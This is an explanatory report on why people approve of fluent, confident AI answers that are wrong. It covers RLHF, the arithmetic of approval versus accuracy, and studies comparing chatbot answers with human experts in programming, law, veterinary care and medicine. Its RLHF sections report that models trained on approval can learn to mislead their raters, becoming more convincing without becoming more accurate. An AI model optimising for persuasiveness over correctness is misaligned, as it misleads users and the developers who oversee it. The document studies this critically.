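# User preference for fluent, confident AI answers that are wrong

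## What is the difference between an answer that satisfies and an answer that is right?

AI chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions in polished, confident prose, and many readers have no quick way to check the answers. Instead, they judge an answer by whether it is clear, stays on topic and sounds confident. This is often good enough, but it also means that people sometimes accept wrong answers, and sometimes prefer them to correct ones. This affects more than the individual reader, because developers use the same kind of judgment to train language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) and to rank them against each other.

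In a case from January 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries written by a language model that appear above its search results, advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that the advice was wrong and that experts considered it "really dangerous". Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called it "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its Overviews are factual and helpful.

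Patients reading that advice could see that it answers the question and fits what most people have heard about fat and health, but not whether it holds for this particular disease, which is what matters. Trying the diet would not tell them much either, because if they grew weaker, the cancer would explain the decline as well as the food would.

**Verified quality** is how good an answer is when someone checks it against a reliable standard, such as expert review, a reference answer or a test that runs. **Perceived quality** is how good the answer seems to the person reading it. **Approval** is any sign that a person accepts or likes an answer, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a choice of one answer over another, or a judgment that the answer is correct. The dietary advice had low verified quality, going by Jewell's review. Its perceived quality among patients is unknown, because the reporters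 took the summaries to charities, medical experts and patient information groups and did not survey people searching. Of the three, only approval is something a company can log easily, which is a large part of why it is used in place of the other two.

### Questions the user can check, and questions the user can't

How much an answer's perceived quality can differ from its verified quality depends on how soon the user finds out whether it was right. Someone who asks for code can run it at once. Someone who asks for a forecast finds out later, usually after acting on it. Someone who asks for medical or legal advice may never find out, because people recover from illnesses with and without good advice, and what a chatbot said about the law goes untested if the dispute never reaches court.

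Even programs, at the easy end of this range, are harder to check than they look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that students with Python experience wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each AI-written program they judged. The benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 tests for each one. A program that gives the right output on two or three small inputs has passed only an undemanding check.

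Economists use the term *credence good* for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni and uses car repair as its running example. The driver can tell whether the car now works, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment, because either would have put it back on the road. Darby and Karni were extending an older scheme of *search goods*, which buyers can inspect before paying, and *experience goods*, which they can judge only after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates these with clothes and wine. The three categories are a loose but useful match for code, forecasts and medical advice.

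Whether something is a credence good also depends on who is buying. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and there is some evidence that this affects the treatment patients get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The same point applies to chatbots, since an accountant can check an answer to a tax question that the accountant's client would find almost impossible to check.

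*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) argues that when consumers use a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, it takes the place of an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. The analogy is limited because the economics of credence goods is mostly about fraud, in which sellers know what the customer needs but provide or charge for something else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explicitly set aside experts who are simply bad at diagnosis. A wrong AI answer is usually closer to that case, in which the patient can end up with the wrong diet without anyone having cheated.

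Without a way to check, readers fall back on cues, and psychologists have studied two of them closely.

*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to take in, and people are more likely to judge a statement true when it feels easy. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that this ease is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has come across are true.

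The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that it serves listeners well when both sides want the same outcome and speakers sound confident in proportion to what they know. But Price et al. (2004) found in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* that students tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably well-calibrated one.

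It makes some sense to trust statements that are easy to take in and people who sound confident, because true statements tend to be easier to take in and people who know more tend to be more confident. But a language model can write fluent, confident sentences about things it has wrong. When it does, fluency and confidence become less reliable signs of accuracy, yet people still rely on them.

### How approval gets into the model

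If approval stopped with the reader, each misjudged answer would do its damage once. But developers also train models on approval. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which was central to the success of the first ChatGPT. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start from a language model that already answers questions. (A raw model only continues text, so they first train it on examples of questions with good answers.)
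2. People look at two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which one they prefer. These records are *preference data*. Some come from paid labellers and some from ordinary users, to whom a chat product occasionally shows two answers side by side.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The language model writes many answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually also restrain the model from drifting too far from where it started.

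The reward model's number has a definite meaning. In the usual formulation, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

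No one in this process has to know the right answer. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often not correct. It is the better of the available answers, perhaps because it is clearer, safer or less wrong, and sometimes all of them are wrong. This is a problem for questions about drug doses, though not for requests such as a poem about a goldfish (Lambert's example), which have no correct answer.

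RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. In mathematics and programming, developers also reward models directly for answers that pass an automatic check, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. They also use AI judges for some of the comparisons that people used to make, although the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is not public. Automatic checks help accuracy, but they exist mainly for questions that users could have checked anyway, so human preference presumably most influences the answers that users are least able to test.

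Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of an answer in RLHF. True correctness is what experts would conclude with no time limit. Human judgment is what an individual concludes in the few minutes available. The reward model's score is an automatic estimate of human judgment. Training raises the score, in the hope that human judgment follows the score and correctness follows human judgment.

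People can generally see when the score differs from human judgment, but it is harder to notice when human judgment differs from what is correct. Wen and colleagues give the example of a 2017 summarisation system whose developers rewarded it for a high ROUGE score, a standard automatic measure of summary quality. It produced barely readable summaries, and anyone who looked at them could tell that something had gone wrong. Looking at the output does not help when human judgment is wrong, because the people checking it are the ones making the mistake, including developers who spot-check their own model's output.

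### The arithmetic of approval

When approval is a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, a simple identity connects it to accuracy:

approval rate = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (false positive rate)

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. The identity is only a count of approved answers, split into right and wrong ones, so it involves no theory of human behaviour.

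In a hypothetical example, a model gives 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. Readers approve 80 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%. After the developers change the model, its answers are more persuasive but no more accurate, and readers approve 85 of the right ones and 65 of the wrong ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
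| Right answers approved | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | 40% | 65% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 67% | 57% |

Approval has risen by 15 percentage points, but no more answers are right than before. Wrong answers that readers used to catch account for 12.5 of those points. Approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the share of approved answers that are right fell from about 67% before the change to 57% after it.

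Someone who saw only the approval rate could easily read this as progress. If readers had stayed as discerning as they were at the start, 75% approval would have required 87.5% accuracy. The same approval rate could come from a much better model or from one that is only more convincing, and telling which requires checking the answers, not collecting more approval data.

Each extra point of accuracy raises approval in proportion to the gap between the share of right answers that readers approve and the share of wrong answers they approve. At first those shares are 80% and 40%, so ten more points of accuracy would raise approval by four points. After the change they are 85% and 65%, and the same improvement would raise approval by two. The less readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, the less a developer who trains a model for approval gains by making it more accurate.

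These numbers are made up, but Wen and colleagues observed the pattern in two small models, where RLHF raised human approval of the answers while barely changing their accuracy.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who discuss this subject tend to confuse three very different claims: that users miss errors, that users rate wrong answers as highly as right ones, and that users choose the wrong answer over the right one.

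A false positive rate above zero is enough to show that people miss errors. Such a rate is almost certain in any difficult subject, so the interesting part is its size. To show that people rate wrong answers as highly as right ones, a study has to collect verdicts on both and find no difference. The readers in the "after" column miss 65 of every 100 errors, which is very poor, but they don't rate the two equally, because they still approve right answers noticeably more often than wrong ones.

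The claim that users choose the wrong answer over the right one is stronger still, and testing it properly requires comparing the two. Suppose the "after" readers see one right and one wrong answer to the same question. They judge each independently, pick the one they approve of, and toss a coin if they approve of both or neither. They will pick the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. A headline saying that users preferred the wrong answer in 40% of cases would be accurate, even though these readers prefer right answers overall.

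Seeing two answers side by side may shift people's preferences in either direction from what separate ratings would predict. If the answers contradict each other, readers can tell that at least one is wrong, which they couldn't learn from a single answer. But the comparison can also make the longer or more polished answer look better. Evidence about how people rate answers therefore can't settle which ones they would choose, or vice versa.

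How that 40% affects a reward model depends heavily on the kind of mistakes readers make. Random mistakes make the preference data noisy, but readers still choose the right answer more often than the wrong one, so the reward model can learn to favour right answers. If readers make mistakes mainly when the wrong answer is long and self-assured, a reward model trained to predict their choices will tend to score long, self-assured answers higher whether or not they are right.

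## Did programmers prefer ChatGPT's wrong answers to correct human ones?

Programmers mostly preferred the human answers. *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The 12 programmers in the study chose the human answer about 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct. But they missed many of ChatGPT's errors, and most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Those two findings led to the common claim that the study shows users choosing wrong AI answers over right human ones.

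The best-known figures come from two separate exercises. The researchers checked 517 ChatGPT answers themselves, while 12 programmers judged answers to just eight questions.

### The check of 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues sampled questions of different ages, types and levels of popularity, each with an *accepted answer*, which the person asking had marked as the solution. They put the questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and labelled its answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials. The labelling took about 216 hours.

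The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% to be verbose. Just over half of the wrong answers had a conceptual error, meaning they missed the point of the question. Of the errors in example code, 48% were faulty logic and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer flags at once. ChatGPT did better on popular questions (55% right) than on obscure ones (42%), presumably because its training data had more about the popular ones.

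The 52% error rate is out of date. Kabir and colleagues tried the newer GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made no new mistakes, its error rate would be about 37%. As of late 2026, the leading models can handle whole programming jobs that would take a professional a day or longer.

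Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, ran a similar comparison with 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They used 363 Stack Overflow questions about the languages engineers use to describe computer hardware, and 19 engineers compared each AI answer with the accepted one. The AI answer missed the core of the accepted answer in 7.7% of cases and covered it only partly in another 41.3%. Hu and colleagues point out that a question can have more than one good solution, so these aren't error rates.

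The verbosity of AI answers has persisted more than their errors have. The engineers flagged 69% of the AI answers as verbose, compared with 6% of the human ones. They still found the AI answer more readable in 58% of cases and the human answer in 35%, although they knew which answer came from the AI.

### What the 12 programmers did

For the user study, Kabir and colleagues recruited 11 students and one professional software engineer, most of whom described themselves as proficient programmers. The researchers picked eight of the 517 questions, including five that ChatGPT had answered wrongly and three that it had answered correctly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer to each question, without being told which was which. They rated both answers, chose the one they preferred, and said which, if either, they thought was incorrect.

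Participants had 20 minutes each and got through about five questions, rating 56 pairs in total. The researchers encouraged them to check the answers with web searches, tutorials and documentation, but did not let them use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

| Average rating out of 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Useful | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Concise | 4.16 | 3.69 |
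| Comprehensive | 3.89 | 3.98 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for comprehensiveness. These programmers penalised errors, or something that went along with them. They also correctly guessed which answer came from a machine 81% of the time, so their general opinion of ChatGPT may have affected their ratings.

Even so, the programmers failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time. That is a lot given that they could compare it with a second answer and look things up, though four minutes per question is not long. Ordinary users can take longer, but they usually see only one answer.

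### Where the 77% comes from

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in a minority of their choices, about 20 in all, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

The choice of questions also raises the figure. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong. The reported 77.27% matches 17 wrong answers out of 22. If correctness played no part and the choices were independent, a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in nine.

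It would be more useful to know how often participants preferred ChatGPT's answer *when it was wrong*, but Kabir and colleagues do not report in how many of the 56 pairs it was wrong. That share need not be five in eight, because participants could skip questions, most ran out of time, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, which gives the early ones more weight.

The reported percentages don't quite fit together either. Participants preferred ChatGPT in 34.82% of cases, which is 19.5 choices out of 56, while 22 choices would be 39%. Perhaps some of the figures are averages of each participant's own rate. Taking the number of wrong answers preferred as somewhere between 15 and 17, the possibilities look like this:

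| Pairs in which ChatGPT was wrong | How often participants preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 20 of 56 (the fewest possible) | 75–85% |
| 35 of 56 (five in eight) | 43–49% |
| 51 of 56 (about the most possible) | 29–33% |

The middle row is the most natural guess. If it is correct, participants were close to evenly split when ChatGPT was wrong, and they chose its answer about twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. But the second group had only three questions, so this difference could easily be due to which questions those were.

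The study shows that experienced programmers sometimes prefer a wrong AI answer to the accepted human one, and probably not rarely, but it can't establish that they usually do. It also doesn't establish that the human answers were all correct, since an accepted answer is only one that satisfied the person asking. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that the accepted answer matched human evaluators' choice of the best answer only 66% of the time. That is a reason for some caution about treating accepted answers as correct, but it doesn't show that a third of them are wrong, because a second-best answer can still be correct.

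Some of the confusion about the study comes from its early versions. The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives 39.34% as the preference rate for ChatGPT, but the body gives 34.82% for preference and 39.34% for missed errors. The version published at the CHI conference in 2024 gives 35% for preference and 39% for missed errors. The preprint also gives two figures for verbosity, 62% in the introduction and 77% in the abstract. Its counts of 248 correct and 259 incorrect answers add up to 507, not the stated total of 517. A count of 269 incorrect answers would fit both that total and the reported 52% of answers that were incorrect.

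### The reasons participants gave

In interviews afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as a main factor in their preferences. Six mentioned language style, of whom four preferred ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two preferred the casual tone of Stack Overflow. One participant said of a ChatGPT answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

Seven participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and its solutions were thorough and readable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching the errors in it. With 12 participants, they could easily have missed such a relation. They also noticed that participants tended to catch an error only when it was obvious, and even then two participants approved and preferred the answer. The participants'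 explanations are self-reported, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence of what caused the mistakes.

The researchers also compared the language of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers, using a program that counts words by psychological category. ChatGPT scored 13% higher on *clout*, a measure of confident, influential language, and used 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". It did not use significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". A separate analysis classed 85% of ChatGPT's answers as positive in tone, against 73% of the human ones. These results fit what the participants said, but the 2,000 pairs include no record of preferences, so they can't show that people preferred ChatGPT's answers because of their confident wording.

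### Do people prefer AI answers in other fields?

Later comparisons have often favoured AI more strongly than this one did, but most did not test whether the answers were right.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked British adults how confident they would feel acting on answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each question had two answers, one written by GPT-4o and one by one of three specialist lawyers. Among 50 people who did not know the source, the AI advice averaged 7.23 on a nine-point scale and the lawyers' advice averaged 6.74. A second group of 78 people also favoured the AI advice, by 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source rated the two about equally.

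The AI answers were shorter than the human ones, averaging 124 words against 170, so length can't easily explain the preference. The AI answers were also harder to read by a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

Nobody checked whether the advice was accurate, and at least one published example gives reason to doubt it. In that example, a homeowner asked about a fence after the council had refused permission for it and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer, a planning specialist, wrote that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. For an ordinary house the two answers conflict, and the lawyer seems more likely to be right. The reported averages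 cover all 18 questions, so they don't show which answer people preferred for this one.

The gap was larger for advice about pets. Griot and Ward (2026) surveyed 201 people for *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*, and 68% preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of a vet with 25 years' experience. Participants trusted ChatGPT's answers 88% of the time and the vet's 80%. The biggest difference was in empathy, where ChatGPT averaged 4.53 out of 5 and the vet 3.35. Perceived quality differed much less (4.28 against 4.03).

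Griot and Ward did not assess clinical accuracy, and they used only two questions and one vet, so the result depends heavily on a few short texts. Members of the public rated the quality of ChatGPT's answers higher than vets and veterinary students did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the vet's answers. This difference bears on accuracy because trained readers may have noticed faults in ChatGPT's answers that the public missed. Griot and Ward point to ChatGPT's occasionally less precise terminology, which is a fairly mild fault.

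People can also prefer AI answers because they are better. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), 16 American law professors answered 40 contract law questions of the kind students ask, then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons. They preferred the AI answer 75% of the time and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

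The judges here were experts, so their preferences are a form of expert review. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers also matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, which removes two of the more obvious ways style could have influenced the judges. There was no answer key, and one of the researchers, Sarath Sanga, said that in law there often isn't a right answer. Still, smooth prose seems unlikely to be the main reason the professors preferred the AI answers. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, similarly reports that former journal editors mostly preferred AI reviews of unpublished research papers to those of well-paid experts.

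People have also preferred human answers to AI ones. *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) describes a questionnaire built on 16 questions that real students had asked. Respondents, who did not know which answers came from AI, favoured the human answer on 12 questions and the AI answer on one. This questionnaire also recorded preferences rather than correctness, so it does not show whether respondents were penalising mathematical errors or just liked the teachers' explanations better.

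Stated preferences may also overstate how much people act on AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. A donation has no right answer, and people may hold firmer views about charity than about planning law. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found that only a minority of Reddit users verified AI legal advice by comparing several models, and that some people acted on advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them.

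## Do lay people trust inaccurate medical answers from chatbots?

Many lay people trust inaccurate medical answers from chatbots, but how often they do varies widely between experiments. In one experiment, members of the public accepted 87% of the AI answers that doctors had graded as less accurate. In another, they accepted 23% of the wrong answers. Differences in how bad the wrong answers were and in who judged them wrong probably explain more of this gap than any difference between the readers.

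### The evidence for overtrust

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four doctors graded the answers, and the researchers sorted 56% into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

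The researchers then recruited 300 people online and split them between three experiments. Each person saw ten questions with one answer each, drawn at random from 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about what they would get by chance. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

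In the second experiment, participants rated the answers without knowing who wrote them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (out of 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

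Low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every row, but none of those differences is statistically significant. High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three rows.

Participants also rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the low-accuracy ones. Those differences weren't significant either, but the gap in validity appeared again in the third experiment, where participants accepted 95–96% of the high-accuracy answers and 86–90% of the low-accuracy ones. They probably noticed something wrong with the low-accuracy answers, but not much.

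Shekar and colleagues' conclusion that people showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice goes further than their data. The doctors graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, but not for harm. The survey also told participants to imagine they were asking their own doctor, which may well have made them more willing to follow the advice.

### How inaccurate were the low-accuracy answers?

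Some answers in the low-accuracy group may not have been inaccurate. The doctors graded each answer Yes (all accurate), Maybe (partly debatable or dependent on the situation) or No (partly inaccurate). An answer with one Yes and three Maybes went into the low-accuracy group, even though none of the four doctors had found anything inaccurate in it. A lot of sound medical advice depends on the situation, so the group probably mixes wrong answers with debatable ones. The 87% is not a true false positive rate, because some of the answers people approved may have been sound.

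The four doctors also knew they were grading an AI. Three of them later graded the HealthTap doctors' answers, again knowing the source. A separate panel of six doctors graded both kinds of answer without knowing the source. Each answer got three grades, for a maximum score of 9.

| Average accuracy score (out of 9) | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Graders knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
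| Graders did not know the source | 8.24 | 8.11 |

The two panels gave the doctors' answers nearly the same score, so the second panel was not simply more generous. Knowing that an answer came from an AI seems to have lowered its score by about a point. The doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the HealthTap doctors'. If they were right, the public's failure to find one is much less alarming.

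The doctors' answers were also a fairly weak comparison. Participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers (3.97 out of 5, against 4.58 for high-accuracy and 4.48 for low-accuracy AI), and the ones reproduced in the paper contain typing errors and garbled sentences. Length does not explain the ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

Even so, some of the AI's mistakes would be very hard for a patient to catch. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3's answer was that it might, but that there was no guarantee. The HealthTap doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the escaped air. GPT-3's answer was short and cautious, and a patient could not tell from it that it had left out the usual cause and treatment.

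### Wrong answers that most people caught

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found much more discerning readers. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot replies, with two accurate replies and one inaccurate one for each of five common complaints.

Participants trusted the inaccurate replies about two points less on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of them judged an accurate reply to be accurate, and 23% said the same of an inaccurate one. Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference to trust. The complaint mattered a good deal:

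| Inaccurate reply about | Judged it accurate | Undecided | Judged it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

The heartburn reply was to ignore the symptom because heartburn is "never dangerous", a sweeping claim that many people would doubt. The headache reply gave eye strain or dehydration as the cause and suggested rest and water, which is roughly what a friend might say.

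Participants thought the chatbot sounded about equally confident whether its replies were worded confidently or tentatively. They rated accurate replies as more confident than inaccurate ones, at about 5.4 out of 7 compared with about 4.0. Perhaps people who spot an error also rate the reply lower on everything else. The two wrong replies that fooled the most people, on headache and chest pain, were also the two worded tentatively. Hedging might make a wrong answer harder to reject, or those two complaints might be harder to judge.

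Disclaimers such as a reminder to consult a doctor had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. For replies with a disclaimer, the share of people who would seek one ranged from 50% for an accurate reply about a rash to 89% for the wrong reply about heartburn. The range was just as wide for replies without a disclaimer. The wording of the disclaimers varied, so the study can't show whether a well-written one would help.

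The study has some serious limits, most of which Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge. They judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without having a clinician check them. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so they can't cleanly separate the effects of the three. They also used only five wrong replies, and their statistical model did not account for differences between replies. Its narrow margin of error (1.9 to 2.1 points) is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to other wrong answers.

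Participants also all saw the replies in the same order. Judging by their numbering, each wrong reply came straight after a correct reply to the same complaint. For example, they would have read that chest pain could be a heart attack and needed an ambulance, then something inaccurate about chest pain. The contradiction probably made the wrong replies easier to catch than if they had been shown alone.

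### Chatbots compared with doctors

Several studies that directly compared chatbots with doctors did not measure accuracy. The most influential, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Three clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the doctors' for both quality and empathy. They judged 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with fewer than 5% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long.

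The raters in that study were clinicians, so it couldn't show what patients would think. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) repeated the study with 1,454 members of the American public and 65 of the original questions. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagining that they had asked the question. They too preferred ChatGPT's replies, rating them higher for quality, trust and empathy.

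Trained coders who didn't know who had written what found that the doctors' replies seemed much more rushed and contained less medical information, so the public may have had good reasons to prefer ChatGPT's. But Ruben and colleagues didn't check the facts in either set. They also left out replies that asked the patient for more information, which made the comparison cleaner but excluded what is sometimes a doctor's best response.

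Richter and colleagues pooled four studies of this kind and found a large advantage in empathy for the AI. Their review excluded studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy, so the result describes how readers perceived the answers.

Doctors who looked for factual errors almost always judged ChatGPT's answers worse than those from a medical advice service. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 real questions about drug treatment that clinicians had sent to the service at Hannover Medical School. Three evaluators compared the service's answers with ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5).

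| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| Preferred the service's answer | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Found factual errors in ChatGPT's answers | 46% | 33% | 56% |
| Found factual errors in the service's answers | 6% | 7% | 17% |

The "beginner" was a qualified doctor, so this result is weak evidence about patients. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and a brand of insulin as a painkiller. A doctor with a year's experience could spot either mistake, but most patients would have to look the drugs up.

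Errors in ChatGPT's answers explain only part of the preference. In at least 37 cases, the beginner chose the service's answer despite finding no factual error in ChatGPT's. The service's answers may have been more useful in those cases, since nearly all the questions concerned a particular patient and a senior doctor had approved each of the service's answers. But the evaluators, who were not told which answers were ChatGPT's, recognised them almost every time, and all three evaluators had co-written the study. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings.

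### Does it help to say that a doctor wrote the answer?

People trust an answer more when they think a doctor wrote it. Ruben and colleagues tested this by telling some participants who really wrote the answer and misleading the others.

| Average trust (out of 5) | ChatGPT wrote it | A doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants believed it came from a doctor | 3.94 | 3.12 |
| Participants believed it came from a chatbot | 3.58 | 2.76 |

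Replies scored 0.36 points higher when participants believed a doctor had written them, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.82 points higher than the doctors' under either label, a difference more than twice as large. Participants gave the most trust to ChatGPT's replies labeled as a doctor's, but they also rated ChatGPT's replies above the doctors' when both were labeled correctly.

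The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues gave a less clear result. They told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers from 4.10 to 4.55, but trust in low-accuracy answers rose only from 3.93 to 4.09, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that the label raises trust only when the answer is also good. The experiment was too small to establish this, with about 33 people per label, and trust in the low-accuracy answers also rose slightly. Adding "assisted by AI" to the doctor label removed the increase in trust for high-accuracy answers.

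Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people who were about to have a hip replacement in Berlin. Most said they would prefer a less accurate human clinician to a more accurate AI working alone.

The same study gives some evidence that patients can be more satisfied with more accurate answers. Ordinary ChatGPT answered the questions of a third of the patients, and a version that drew on the hospital's own documents answered those of another third. A doctor read the replies aloud in both groups. Made-up information appeared in 38% of the ordinary version's replies and 10% of the customised version's, and patients were more satisfied with the information from the customised version. Its replies were also clearer and more complete, so patients may have preferred them without noticing the errors in the ordinary version's.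 Each group had only 12 people, and Donner and colleagues assigned patients to groups in order of arrival, not at random.

### What happens when people use the advice

Judging an answer on a survey is easier than using a chatbot to decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of an illness, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having it. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain it. Some had to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website.

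On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

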